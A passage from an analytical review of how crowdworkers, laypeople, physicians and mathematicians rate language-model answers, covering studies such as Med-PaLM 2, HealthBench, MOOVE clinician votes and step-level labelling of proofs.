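By these ratings, crowdworkers would prefer a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one about 58% of the time, while the better-educated group would do so about 31% of the time. Crowdworkers would prefer a correct answer to a badly wrong one of the same length only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the better-educated group. The better-educated group judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so its ratings are rough, but the difference between the groups is large.

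Rating accuracy separately from helpfulness and language didn't help the crowdworkers spot major errors. In Wu and Aji's experiment, short answers with major errors scored 955 for accuracy, and short correct answers scored 963.

Many of the planted errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji also left out questions on mathematics and coding, because judging those would take special knowledge. The better-educated group's advantage therefore probably came from more careful reading rather than specialist knowledge.

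## Medicine: physicians and laypeople judging the same answers

A physician can usually tell whether a medical answer is right, but the patient has to understand it and decide what to do. Researchers have therefore asked both groups to rate models' answers. But they have mostly asked each group different questions, which makes it hard to tell how much physicians and laypeople disagree.

### Two rating forms

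*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from Med-PaLM 2, a language model Google had adapted for medicine, with physicians' answers to 1,066 health questions from members of the public. Fifteen physicians rated the answers. A few of them had also written some of the answers, but nobody rated their own work. The raters saw two answers side by side without knowing the source of either, and picked one or declared a tie on each of nine rating questions.

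| Question put to physicians | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better reflects medical consensus? | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Which shows better reading comprehension? | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| Which shows better recall of knowledge? | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Which shows better reasoning? | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Which has more inaccurate or irrelevant content? | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
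| Which omits more important information? | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| Which is more biased for a demographic group? | 1.3% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| Which could cause more severe harm? | 6.4% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Which is more likely to cause harm? | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |

The model did better on every rating question except the one about inaccurate or irrelevant content. Length probably explains some of this. In a smaller sample of 140 medical questions, the median answer from Med-PaLM 2 had 794 characters and the median physician's answer about 338. A longer answer leaves out fewer facts, and the model lost on the rating question where extra text is most likely to count against it. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped. The physicians who wrote the answers had unlimited time and could use reference materials, but they had seen no examples of what raters would prefer.

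When physicians rated answers from the smaller sample one at a time, they judged that 91.7% of the model's answers and 92.1% of the physician-written answers agreed with medical consensus. These similar rates are compatible with the lopsided comparisons in the table, because raters can prefer a slightly fuller answer nearly every time even when both answers are acceptable.

The lay raters, six people in India with no medical background, filled in a different form from the physicians'. They rated each answer on its own for whether it addressed what the person wanted to know and how helpful it was. They compared Med-PaLM 2 only with its predecessor, Med-PaLM. They judged that 89.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers directly addressed the question, against 73.6% of Med-PaLM's, and rated 64.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers "extremely helpful", against 17.1% of Med-PaLM's.

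Physicians who rated the same two models one answer at a time found a significant difference on only three of twelve questions, all about reasoning or incorrect knowledge. So the lay raters distinguished the models more sharply than the physicians did. The lay raters may have noticed a real improvement, since physicians also preferred Med-PaLM 2 when they compared answers side by side (57.3% to 21.5% on medical consensus). But Med-PaLM 2's answers were also longer, and both groups may have preferred longer answers.

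Giving the groups different forms makes sense because a layperson can't judge whether an answer reflects medical consensus, and a physician who already knows the answer is badly placed to judge whether it would help someone who doesn't. But because the forms differ, these ratings can't show whether a layperson and a physician would have picked the same answer from a pair.

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), an earlier evaluation of the first Med-PaLM, allows a rough comparison. Lay raters found 90.8% of clinicians' answers helpful, compared with 80.1% of Med-PaLM's and 59.6% of those from Flan-PaLM, a model without the medical adaptation. Clinician raters judged that nothing important was missing from 88.9%, 84.7% and 52.4% of the answers respectively. Both groups therefore ranked the three sources in the same order, although they were answering different questions.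 According to the paper's peer-reviewed version, only one clinician from a panel of nine rated each answer, so a different rater could easily have changed the verdict on an individual answer.

### Inaccurate answers that readers accept

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested more directly whether laypeople notice inaccurate advice. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was already old, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". On the combined scores, 56% of the answers counted as high accuracy and 44% as low.

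The researchers then selected 30 answers by doctors and 30 model answers from each accuracy group. In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each rated ten randomly chosen answers without being told who had written them. They imagined being the patient who asked the question. Except in the first row, the figures below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Lay ratings | Doctors | Model, high accuracy | Model, low accuracy |
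|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants accepted 87% of the model's low-accuracy answers as valid and were fairly willing to follow them. They rated the high-accuracy answers significantly better than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, while the low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' on those measures. Participants understood both kinds of model answer better than the doctors' answers. Differences in what they would do next were not significant.

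Participants rated the high-accuracy answers slightly above the low-accuracy ones. A rater who compared one answer from each group using her yes-or-no validity verdicts, and tossed a coin when they matched, would choose the more accurate answer about 54% of the time (50% plus half of the eight-point gap). If she used her trust ratings instead, she would choose it about 56% of the time, assuming those ratings are roughly normally distributed. These figures are only illustrative, because the model wrote one answer per question, so the two groups contain answers to different questions.

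A separate group of 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or a model had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear for the title's claim that people "over trust" the model. An answer that got one "yes" and three "maybes" fell into the low-accuracy group, so some answers in that group may have been unclear or incomplete rather than wrong. The physicians who sorted the answers also knew that a model had written them. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to rate the model's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, and they found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four physicians, who knew the source, rated the model's answers as much less accurate than the doctors'. The two panels were different people, but the result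 suggests that knowing the source made the original physicians harsher, so some answers in the low-accuracy group might have passed a blind review.

The doctors' answers were also an easy standard to beat. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* notes that doctors tend to volunteer on such forums and were probably trying to be useful rather than thorough. One person asked whether medical marijuana would interact with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker. The doctor began by objecting to the person's description of pacemakers and ended with "zero basis to believe healthy". The model's answer was that research was limited and that the person should consult a healthcare provider first. This answer is so cautious that it is generic, but it is much easier to follow than the doctor's.

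In other cases the doctor's answer was clearly more useful. Someone with subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix it. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described how a drainage tube treats it. The model answered in one sentence that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A reader without medical training has little reason to reject the model's answer, since it sounds appropriately careful.

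The doctors' and the model's answers didn't differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula, so neither explains why participants found the model easier to understand. But such formulas count syllables and sentence lengths. They don't measure typing errors or abrupt changes of subject, which were common in the doctors' answers. In the Med-PaLM evaluation, where clinicians wrote carefully for a lay audience, lay raters found the clinicians' answers more helpful than the models'. This suggests that laypeople were responding more to the quality of the writing than to anything specific to machine-written answers.

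Shekar and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that inaccurate answers led people to seek unnecessary medical attention. They had no reference answer for whether the imagined patient needed care, and seeing a doctor may be the safest response to a bad answer.

### Patient questions put to newer models

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible*, used more capable models. They took 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions, and asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro for concise replies. Five physicians and ten laypeople each rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote each one. All ratings were from 1 to 5, with higher scores better except for potential harm.

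| Average rating | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

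Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians separated the models clearly while the lay ratings were uniformly favourable. This is true of trust, where the models differ by only 0.15 points, but the other lay ratings did distinguish between the models. On actionability (whether an answer gives clear steps to take), the lay ratings put the models in the same order as the physicians' accuracy ratings did, with a larger gap between first and last (0.71 points against 0.54). On ease of understanding, the order was reversed. A developer who asked these laypeople only whether they trusted the answers would have learned very little.

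The physicians flagged invented facts in at most one of 150 ratings for any model. Their ratings of the models differed most on completeness, where ChatGPT and Gemini were 1.21 points apart. Afolabi and colleagues limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have affected its score.

Across questions, laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate or more complete (correlations of −0.37 and −0.38, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This is plausible, because a fuller answer contains more to take in.

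The evidence for this pattern is weak, though. With 30 questions, the true correlations could be anywhere from about −0.65 to almost zero. Claude's and Gemini's answers didn't show the pattern. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 correlations of this kind, of which about two would look significant by chance alone. Eight did, so some probably reflect a real relationship, but the two negative ones only just passed the threshold.

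Laypeople's trust seemed to follow how logically consistent an answer was more than how accurate it was, though a consistent answer can still rest on a false premise. For ChatGPT, trust correlated at 0.50 with the physicians' ratings of logical consistency and at only 0.03 with their ratings of accuracy. For Gemini, trust correlated with both (0.45 and 0.47), and for Claude with neither.

The raters were also a narrow group. The laypeople were about 25 on average, nine of the ten lived in Europe, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree. Most of the physicians were still in specialist training. The results are weak evidence of how, for example, a 75-year-old with heart failure would rate the same answers. The panels' averaged ratings were only moderately consistent, and physicians often disagree with one another about answers like these.

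### When simpler wording loses something

Ease and accuracy can conflict over a single term. Kafle, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, built a system that rewrites information about diabetes for patients. Its instructions include about 30 fixed substitutions, such as "blood sugar test" for "glycated haemoglobin". Ten participants rated the answers for ease, trust and satisfaction, and in 45 of their 49 responses they said they would use the system again.

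Calling a glycated haemoglobin test a "blood sugar test" makes the sentence easier to read but ambiguous. Glycated haemoglobin reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, whereas the finger-prick test that many people with diabetes also use measures their current level. A patient who reads that she needs a blood sugar test twice a year may think she has already done it that morning. A physician would notice the ambiguity at once, but the patient would probably give the sentence full marks for clarity because she doesn't know there are two tests.

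### A missing warning sign

Omissions are harder for a layperson to catch, because there is no doubtful statement to look up. Suppose a man writes that his lower back has hurt since he moved house five days ago. One model replies, "Most back pain like this settles within a few weeks. Keep moving, use a heat pack, and see your doctor if it hasn't improved in a month." Everything in this answer is reasonable, and it is short, reassuring and tells him what to do.

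A physician would notice that the answer doesn't mention numbness around the groin or difficulty urinating. These can be signs of pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which needs urgent treatment to prevent permanent damage. Few people with back pain have this condition, so the answer would serve most readers well. But a physician also judges the answer on what it leaves out, which the man can't do. He might well give it five out of five for ease, trust and actionability, and only the trust rating would be wrong.

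Suppose a second model gives the same advice and adds, "Seek emergency assessment if you develop saddle anaesthesia or urinary retention." The physician would prefer this answer because it includes the warning. She may not notice that the warning is useless to the patient, because she has known what "saddle anaesthesia" means for twenty years. The man finds this answer harder to read and prefers the first one. His label would push a reward model towards leaving the warning out, although he is right that the second answer is harder to read. Both raters would probably be happy with "Go to hospital straight away if you go numb around your groin or find it hard to pee."

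Asking him how easy the answer was is a weak way to find this out, because a reader can find a text easy and still misunderstand it, as with the blood sugar test. A better question would be "What would make you go to hospital?", because a physician can check the reply against the warning the answer was supposed to convey.

### Which questions each group can answer

Laypeople can judge better than physicians whether an answer is clear and whether it addresses what they wanted to know. A physician can guess, but she already knows the vocabulary and usually doesn't share the worry that prompted the question. The division below follows from the experiments and examples above.

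| Rating question | Physicians | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the advice medically correct? | Yes, within their field | Rarely |
| Is an important warning missing? | Yes | Rarely |
| Is the stated urgency right? | Yes | Rarely |
| Does it address what the person wanted to know? | Partly | Yes, especially the person who asked |
| Is it easy to understand? | Poorly | Yes, and a comprehension question is better |
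| What would you do after reading it? | Can only guess | Yes, though people may act differently in practice |
| Do you trust it? | Bears on accuracy if they don't know the source | Predicts use, but is weak evidence of accuracy |

The harm an answer may cause depends on how bad the result would be if someone followed it and on how likely people are to follow it. Physicians can judge how bad the result would be, but when a form asks them how likely an answer is to cause harm, they have to guess whether people would follow it. Shekar and colleagues asked laypeople how likely they were to follow medical advice, and got similar responses for accurate and inaccurate advice. A dangerous recommendation in a muddled answer may do less damage than a milder mistake that thousands of readers find clear and convincing, so harm ratings from physicians alone could rank the two in the wrong order.

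## Clinicians as raters: preference, safety and disagreement

A physician's preference label doesn't show whether she caught a dangerous dose or liked the clearer layout. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected clinicians' choices and separate scores, so they could check how often clinicians chose the answer they had rated as safer.

### One vote and several scores

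The data came from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform on which clinicians test language models. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The questions ranged from short queries about guidelines to full case descriptions.

Clinicians also scored the answers on several criteria, from −2 (dangerous or seriously misleading) to +2 (strong). A score of −1 meant that an answer could mislead or left out an important constraint, and +1 meant that it was good with minor issues. Elhassan and colleagues focused on accuracy and harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations). They counted any score of −1 or below as a failure.

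Only 5,168 of the comparisons, about a fifth, had all the information needed to check the choices against the scores. For each criterion, the researchers compared the two answers' scores and reported two rates. The "contradiction" rate is the share of votes in which the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one. The "non-informativeness" rate is the share in which it scored lower or the same.

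| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the criteria that the clinician had scored.

Clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study very rarely preferred an answer that they considered less safe. When a clinician gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, she chose the higher-scoring one 93% of the time (54.0% of all votes, out of the 58.0% where the scores differed). For accuracy, the figure was 97%. Elhassan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety. They stress that 46.0% of votes carried "no positive safety signal" on harmlessness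 and 39.0% carried none on accuracy, but nearly all of these votes were ties, in which the clinician gave both answers the same score.

Frequent ties are also normal on a five-point scale. If half of all answers scored +1 and the other half +2, two unrelated answers would tie half the time. When both answers are safe, safety gives raters no reason to prefer either, so it is sensible to choose the clearer one.

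A tie can also mean that both answers are dangerous. Suppose two answers recommend the same tenfold overdose and both score −2. The clinician picks the one that explains the dosing schedule better, and a reward model trained on her vote learns to favour it. The non-informativeness rate counts this vote the same as a choice between two excellent answers, so it can't show how many ties are between dangerous ones.

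The low contradiction rates may also be underestimates, because the same person chose an answer and scored it. A clinician who already prefers answer B may give it higher scores to match, much as the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues let a general impression affect their judgments of specific qualities. A second clinician who scored the answers without seeing the vote would probably contradict it more often. In MOOVE, clinicians agreed with one another less on accuracy than on harmlessness.

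### Safety and presentation overlap

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict each vote from different groups of features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − ℓ(model) / ℓ(coin toss)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model or the coin toss assigns to the clinicians' actual votes. A pseudo-R² of 0 means that the features predict votes no better than a coin toss, and 1 means perfect prediction. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual votes is 0.5^(1 − R²).

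| Features used for prediction | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusing or escalating | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The researchers call the second group "surface" features and conclude that these outweigh safety. But surface features alone reach a pseudo-R² of 0.588, only slightly above the 0.551 for safety scores alone, and the two groups overlap heavily. The full model reaches only 0.731, less than we would expect if the groups were independent. Adding the safety scores to the surface features raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.14, and adding the surface features to the safety scores raises it by about 0.18. The remaining 0.41 could be attributed to either group, because answers that were accurate and harmless also tended to be clear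 and complete.

"Surface" is also a misleading name for this group, since length is the only plainly superficial feature in it. In the earlier back pain example, the missing warning would lower an answer's completeness score, and the term "saddle anaesthesia" could lower its clarity score. Clinicians tended to choose longer answers, but the regression groups length with completeness and clarity, so it doesn't show how often length alone decided a vote.

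Few answers refused or escalated (for example, by telling a patient to seek urgent care), so these behaviors couldn't have explained many votes. The result for refusals and escalation therefore doesn't mean that clinicians were indifferent to caution.

Within individual specialties, the surface features again predicted votes somewhat better than the safety scores did, with the largest gap in urology. Elhassan and colleagues take this to confirm that expertise doesn't protect raters from what they call the "fluency trap". But every rater was a clinician, and testing that claim would have required people without medical training to judge the same pairs.

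### Rankings and failure rates

The study's strongest practical argument is that clinicians can like two models about equally even when one fails on harmlessness much more often, which would matter to a hospital choosing between them. The two models clinicians liked best, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had Bradley-Terry scores of 0.82 and 0.73. By the usual formula, clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS 120B to Gemini 2.5 Flash about 52% of the time. But GPT-OSS 120B failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

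These failure rates may not reflect the models, because the models didn't answer the same questions. Clinicians in different specialties chose models that suited their work. Only models that could read images received electrocardiograms, and 86.9% of the answers about those failed for accuracy. Llama 3.3 had no accuracy failures despite ranking second to last in preference, but the 95% confidence interval for its average accuracy runs from 1.01 to 2.32 on a scale that ends at 2, which suggests that it received very few ratings. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the table to compare models directly.

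Some of the figures are also inconsistent. No model in the main table failed on harmlessness in more than 18.0% of ratings, but a breakdown by question length shows failure rates of 22.0% for short questions and 36.9% for long ones. A chart shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but across the twelve models in the table the correlation is close to zero. The comparisons between models are therefore much weaker evidence than the votes and scores of individual clinicians.

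As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed any vote in which the rejected answer had scored higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then recalculated the ranking. Based on the contradiction rates, this would reverse at most about 6% of the scored votes. It would not change any ties, including a tie between two answers that both recommended an overdose.

Reporting failure rates separately, which they also recommend, deals with that case. A developer could first discard every answer that scores −1 or below on harmlessness, then use preferences only to choose among the rest. The clinician could still prefer the clearer answer, but her preference would no longer hide that both were dangerous.

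### HealthBench replaces the vote with criteria

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots, in May 2025. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, setting out in advance what a good answer should contain, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties, with about 48,000 criteria in total.

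Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides only whether the answer meets it. For the man with back pain, a rubric might give 10 points for listing the urgent warning signs in plain language, 4 for advising him to keep moving, and −8 for recommending a week in bed. A physician grading the answer then makes three small judgments instead of forming one overall impression. Writing such rubrics takes physicians many more hours than voting does.

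With separate criteria, the people who set the points still have to weigh one quality against another. An answer that met all three criteria in the example would total 6 points despite its bad advice about bed rest. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because strengths can make up for failures. Its own scoring gives no credit to an answer that falls below a threshold set with physicians' help, but an answer could still pass by meeting many routine criteria while missing the most important one.

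The language model GPT-4.1 grades responses in HealthBench. OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. This comparison is a reasonable check on whether the model can replace a physician as a grader, but not on whether its verdicts are right.

### Where physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagree, using 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consisted of a conversation, a model's answer and one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, most disagreements had no majority verdict.

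Physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they judged the criteria to be met 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" that often at random would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa is therefore roughly 0.36. If every case had a right verdict and physicians erred independently, this level of agreement would imply that each was right about 87% of the time. If they shared errors, the true figure would be lower.

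Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts between the physicians, the criteria and everything else.

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The physician's share measures general leniency. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would mark criteria as met only about 7 percentage points more often. When the researchers removed the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, disagreement fell by just 0.06 points. Dismissing harsh graders would therefore hardly reduce disagreement.

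The criterion's share is larger because some criteria are easier to meet. But the criterion explained less than 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed about a case.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to individual physicians being inconsistent between occasions. This overstates the disagreement because their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences in whether answers meet a criterion.

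The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If "met" is coded as 1 and "not met" as 0, two matching verdicts have a variance of 0 and two different ones have a sample variance of 0.5. About 22% of pairs differ, so the average variance within a case is 0.11, or about 61% of the total of 0.18. The criterion accounts for another 16%, leaving roughly 23% for differences between answers that physicians agreed on. By this estimate, disagreement is still the largest part of the variation, but about three-fifths of it rather than four-fifths.

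Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement. For part of the dataset, physicians had separately classified the kind of uncertainty in each question.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. One physician may assume a typical weight and accept an answer with a dose, while another may think the model should have asked for the weight first. When the medical evidence is uncertain, however, both physicians may know this and agree that a good answer should admit it. This would explain why this kind of uncertainty didn't increase disagreement.

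Adding the missing details to the questions should therefore reduce disagreement only a little, since these categories explained 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. It would also make the test less realistic, because real parents sometimes forget to mention their child's weight.

More votes would average out individual inconsistency but not stable differences of opinion. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so the data can't be used to separate these two sources of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal cells that were hard to classify and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Inconsistency could therefore account for much of the disagreement, although classifying tissue is a different task from checking a chatbot's answer.

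### Settling disputes before the grading

More effort went into agreeing on the criteria for OpenAI's later health benchmarks. For *HealthBench Professional*, which uses conversations written by clinicians, three or more physicians wrote the rubrics and settled differences over three phases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* announced a benchmark for mental health conversations that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists independently wrote criteria for each of 1,215 synthetic conversations, and a third reviewed their proposals.

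Having two specialists write their lists separately is useful because the second may think of a danger the first missed. If they worked together from the start, one might just accept the other's list. The third specialist can also remove a criterion that reflects only one colleague's habits.

But these procedures only settle what an answer should contain. The disagreements in HealthBench arose later, when physicians decided whether a particular answer met a criterion. Two psychiatrists may agree that a reply should "explore the risk of self-harm" and still disagree about whether one tactful question is enough. In MentalHealthBench, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol makes that decision. Because it is the only grader, each conversation gets one verdict, and the results don't show which verdicts a panel of psychiatrists would dispute. Diario TI points out that OpenAI designed the benchmark, chose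 the grader and published the results, so the scores aren't an independent clinical validation.

Physicians may be more reliable when they write criteria than when they answer questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on HealthBench Professional even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. This is compatible with physicians having set the standard, because several colleagues revising a checklist can include points that one physician would forget when writing a reply. However, OpenAI was testing its own model, and physicians rarely write long chat messages at work.

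Even with well-written criteria, an overall score can be uninformative. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of them, suicidal crises 4.5% and psychosis 0.9%, or about 89, 15 and 3 conversations. A model could handle all three psychosis conversations badly with no visible effect on its overall score. Reporting results by condition would reveal those failures, but three conversations are far too few to measure how well a model deals with psychosis.

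### Specialists outside their specialty

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians are less reliable on cases outside their own field, as we would expect given that expertise is narrow. They found no effect, but their test was weak. The dataset doesn't record the physicians' specialties, so they guessed each one from the fields of the cases the physician had graded, which a language model had assigned. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases were in that physician's most common field. They acknowledge that the test could easily have missed a real effect.

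In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) built a system that diagnoses patients by questioning them, and tested it on simulated patients. Three board-certified physicians read 41 dialogues, each with two possible replies from the patient, and either chose the one more like a real patient's or marked the two as comparable. The physicians were judging how patients talk rather than whether medical advice was right, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels on medical answers.

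One physician, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 of the 41 scenarios as comparable. Most of these didn't involve the digestive system. In an interview, the gastroenterologist explained that vague replies seemed very realistic for digestive complaints, but that it was harder to judge respiratory and circulatory cases after many years without seeing such patients. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the three physicians this was. The figures here follow its table of agreement rates.)

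Won and colleagues argue that the physicians disagreed because they had limited confidence outside their specialties, rather than because they really differed about which replies were realistic. They note that agreement rose sharply in the 19 scenarios where the gastroenterologist made a choice.

| Pair of physicians | Agreement, all 41 scenarios | Agreement, 19 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterologist and second physician | 34.1% | 68.4% |
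| Gastroenterologist and surgeon | 29.3% | 63.2% |
| Second physician and surgeon | 41.5% | 42.1% |

Much of this increase comes from leaving out 22 scenarios in which the gastroenterologist had always answered "comparable". Judging by the percentages, the second physician gave that answer in only one of them and the surgeon in none, so excluding them was bound to raise the gastroenterologist's agreement with both. The other two physicians' agreement rate was no higher in the remaining 19 scenarios than in all 41. The gastroenterologist's lack of confidence explains the 22 ties, but not why the other two disagreed in more than half of the scenarios.

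The gastroenterologist was willing to admit uncertainty. If the form had required a choice, it would have recorded 22 more preferences that looked just like confident ones. But a rater may press "comparable" either because the replies are equally good or because she can't tell which is better. A separate option for "outside my field" would let the developer keep the real ties and send the other cases to a cardiologist or a lung specialist.

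## Mathematics: labelling each step of a solution or proof

Mathematicians mostly agree that each step of a valid proof must follow from the assumptions or from earlier steps, whereas physicians can disagree about what a good answer should contain. When two mathematicians disagree about a proof, one has often missed something. But a proof may have many steps, and one bad step can make the rest worthless.

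### A right answer from a wrong argument

A rater who looks only at the final answer can't tell a sound solution from a lucky one. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

Language models' mistakes are usually less obvious. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a solution by OpenAI's o3. The task was to find every strictly increasing function g on the real numbers that takes every real value and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model correctly answered g(x) = 5x.

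In step-level labelling, a rater judges each step of a solution separately. One common scheme uses "positive" for a correct and useful step, "negative" for a wrong or unjustified one, and "neutral" for one that is neither wrong nor clearly helpful. Here is how a rater might label a shortened version of o3's solution.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try a linear function, g(x) = ax + b. | Neutral | A reasonable experiment, but the problem doesn't say that g is linear |
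| 2. Then g(g(x)) = a²x + ab + b, which must equal (a + 20)x + b. | Positive | The algebra is right |
| 3. So ab = 0. If a were 0, g would be constant, so b = 0. | Positive | A constant function isn't strictly increasing |
| 4. Also a² = a + 20, so a is 5 or −4. Since g increases, a = 5. | Positive | Both roots are right, and −4 gives a decreasing function |
| 5. Check: g(g(x)) = 25x = 5x + 20x. | Positive | 5x is a solution |
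| 6. Therefore 5x is the only solution. | Negative | The argument covers only linear functions |

Luong and colleagues note that this would earn little or no credit in a competition. It doesn't rule out all the other functions. To do so, start from any number x₀. Since g is strictly increasing and takes every value, we can apply it both forwards and backwards. This gives a sequence, infinite in both directions, in which each term is g of the one before, so xₙ₊₂ = xₙ₊₁ + 20xₙ. Every such sequence has the form A·5ⁿ + B·(−4)ⁿ. Putting x = 0 into the original equation shows that g(0) = 0, so for every x, g(x) has the same sign as x. But if B weren't zero, the terms far enough back would alternate in sign, because going backwards the powers of 4 shrink more slowly than the powers of 5. So B is zero, and g(x₀) = 5x₀.

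A rater with olympiad experience might become suspicious before finding this argument, because o3's solution hardly uses the condition that g takes every real value. Without that experience, the rater would see five lines of correct algebra and a correct answer.

If a developer rewards the solution for its final answer, training reinforces all six steps, including the unjustified one. Rewarding final answers also discourages the good steps in a solution that ends in a wrong answer, along with the bad one. Step-level labels avoid both problems, but a rater has to read every line.

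Models can score much lower on valid proofs than on final answers. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts check the reasoning behind correct final answers to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of o3 by almost 30%, although the two models had similar scores for final answers.

### Step labels, from people and from programs

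In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on final answers with training on reasoning, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer.

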